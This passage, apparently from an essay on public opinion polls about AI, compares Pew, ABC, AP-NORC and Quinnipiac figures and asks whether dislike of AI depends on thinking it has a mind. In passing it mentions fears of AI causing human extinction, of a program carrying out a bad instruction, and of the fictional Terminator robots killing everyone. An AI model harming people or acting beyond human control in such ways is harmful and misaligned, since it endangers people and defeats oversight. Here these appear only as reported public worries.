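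The 57% and Pew's 40% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that opinion collapsed between February and October. Pew asked about the next 20 years and let people answer that AI would be equally good and bad, which 31% did. Another 13% weren't sure. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone chose one side or the other.

Polls on the pace of AI show the same problem. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, almost the same as the 63% in Pew's February survey. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, so the similar percentages don't show that opinion stayed the same.

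### Disliking AI and denying that it has a mind

The public's hostility to AI doesn't necessarily mean that people think machines are nothing like them, because most of the complaints don't depend on whether AI has a mind. For example, the main reasons people gave Quinnipiac for opposing local data centres were electricity costs, water use and noise.

Some fears of AI may involve seeing more of a mind in it. In AIMS, perceived threat and perceived mind both rose between 2021 and 2023. Most people in the May 2024 survey expected an AI with subjective experience to be more dangerous than one without it. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. Some of them may imagine a machine that hates people, while others may imagine a program that is very effective at carrying out a bad instruction.

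Conversely, someone can be fond of AI because she thinks it isn't conscious, and so feels free to ask it about her tax return at three in the morning.

The same goes for the roughly eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll who want the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the poll, is afraid that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which he said robots "came back and killed everybody". Either fear would be a reason to want humans in control, even though a truck could replace him without having a mind and the robots in the film have aims of their own.
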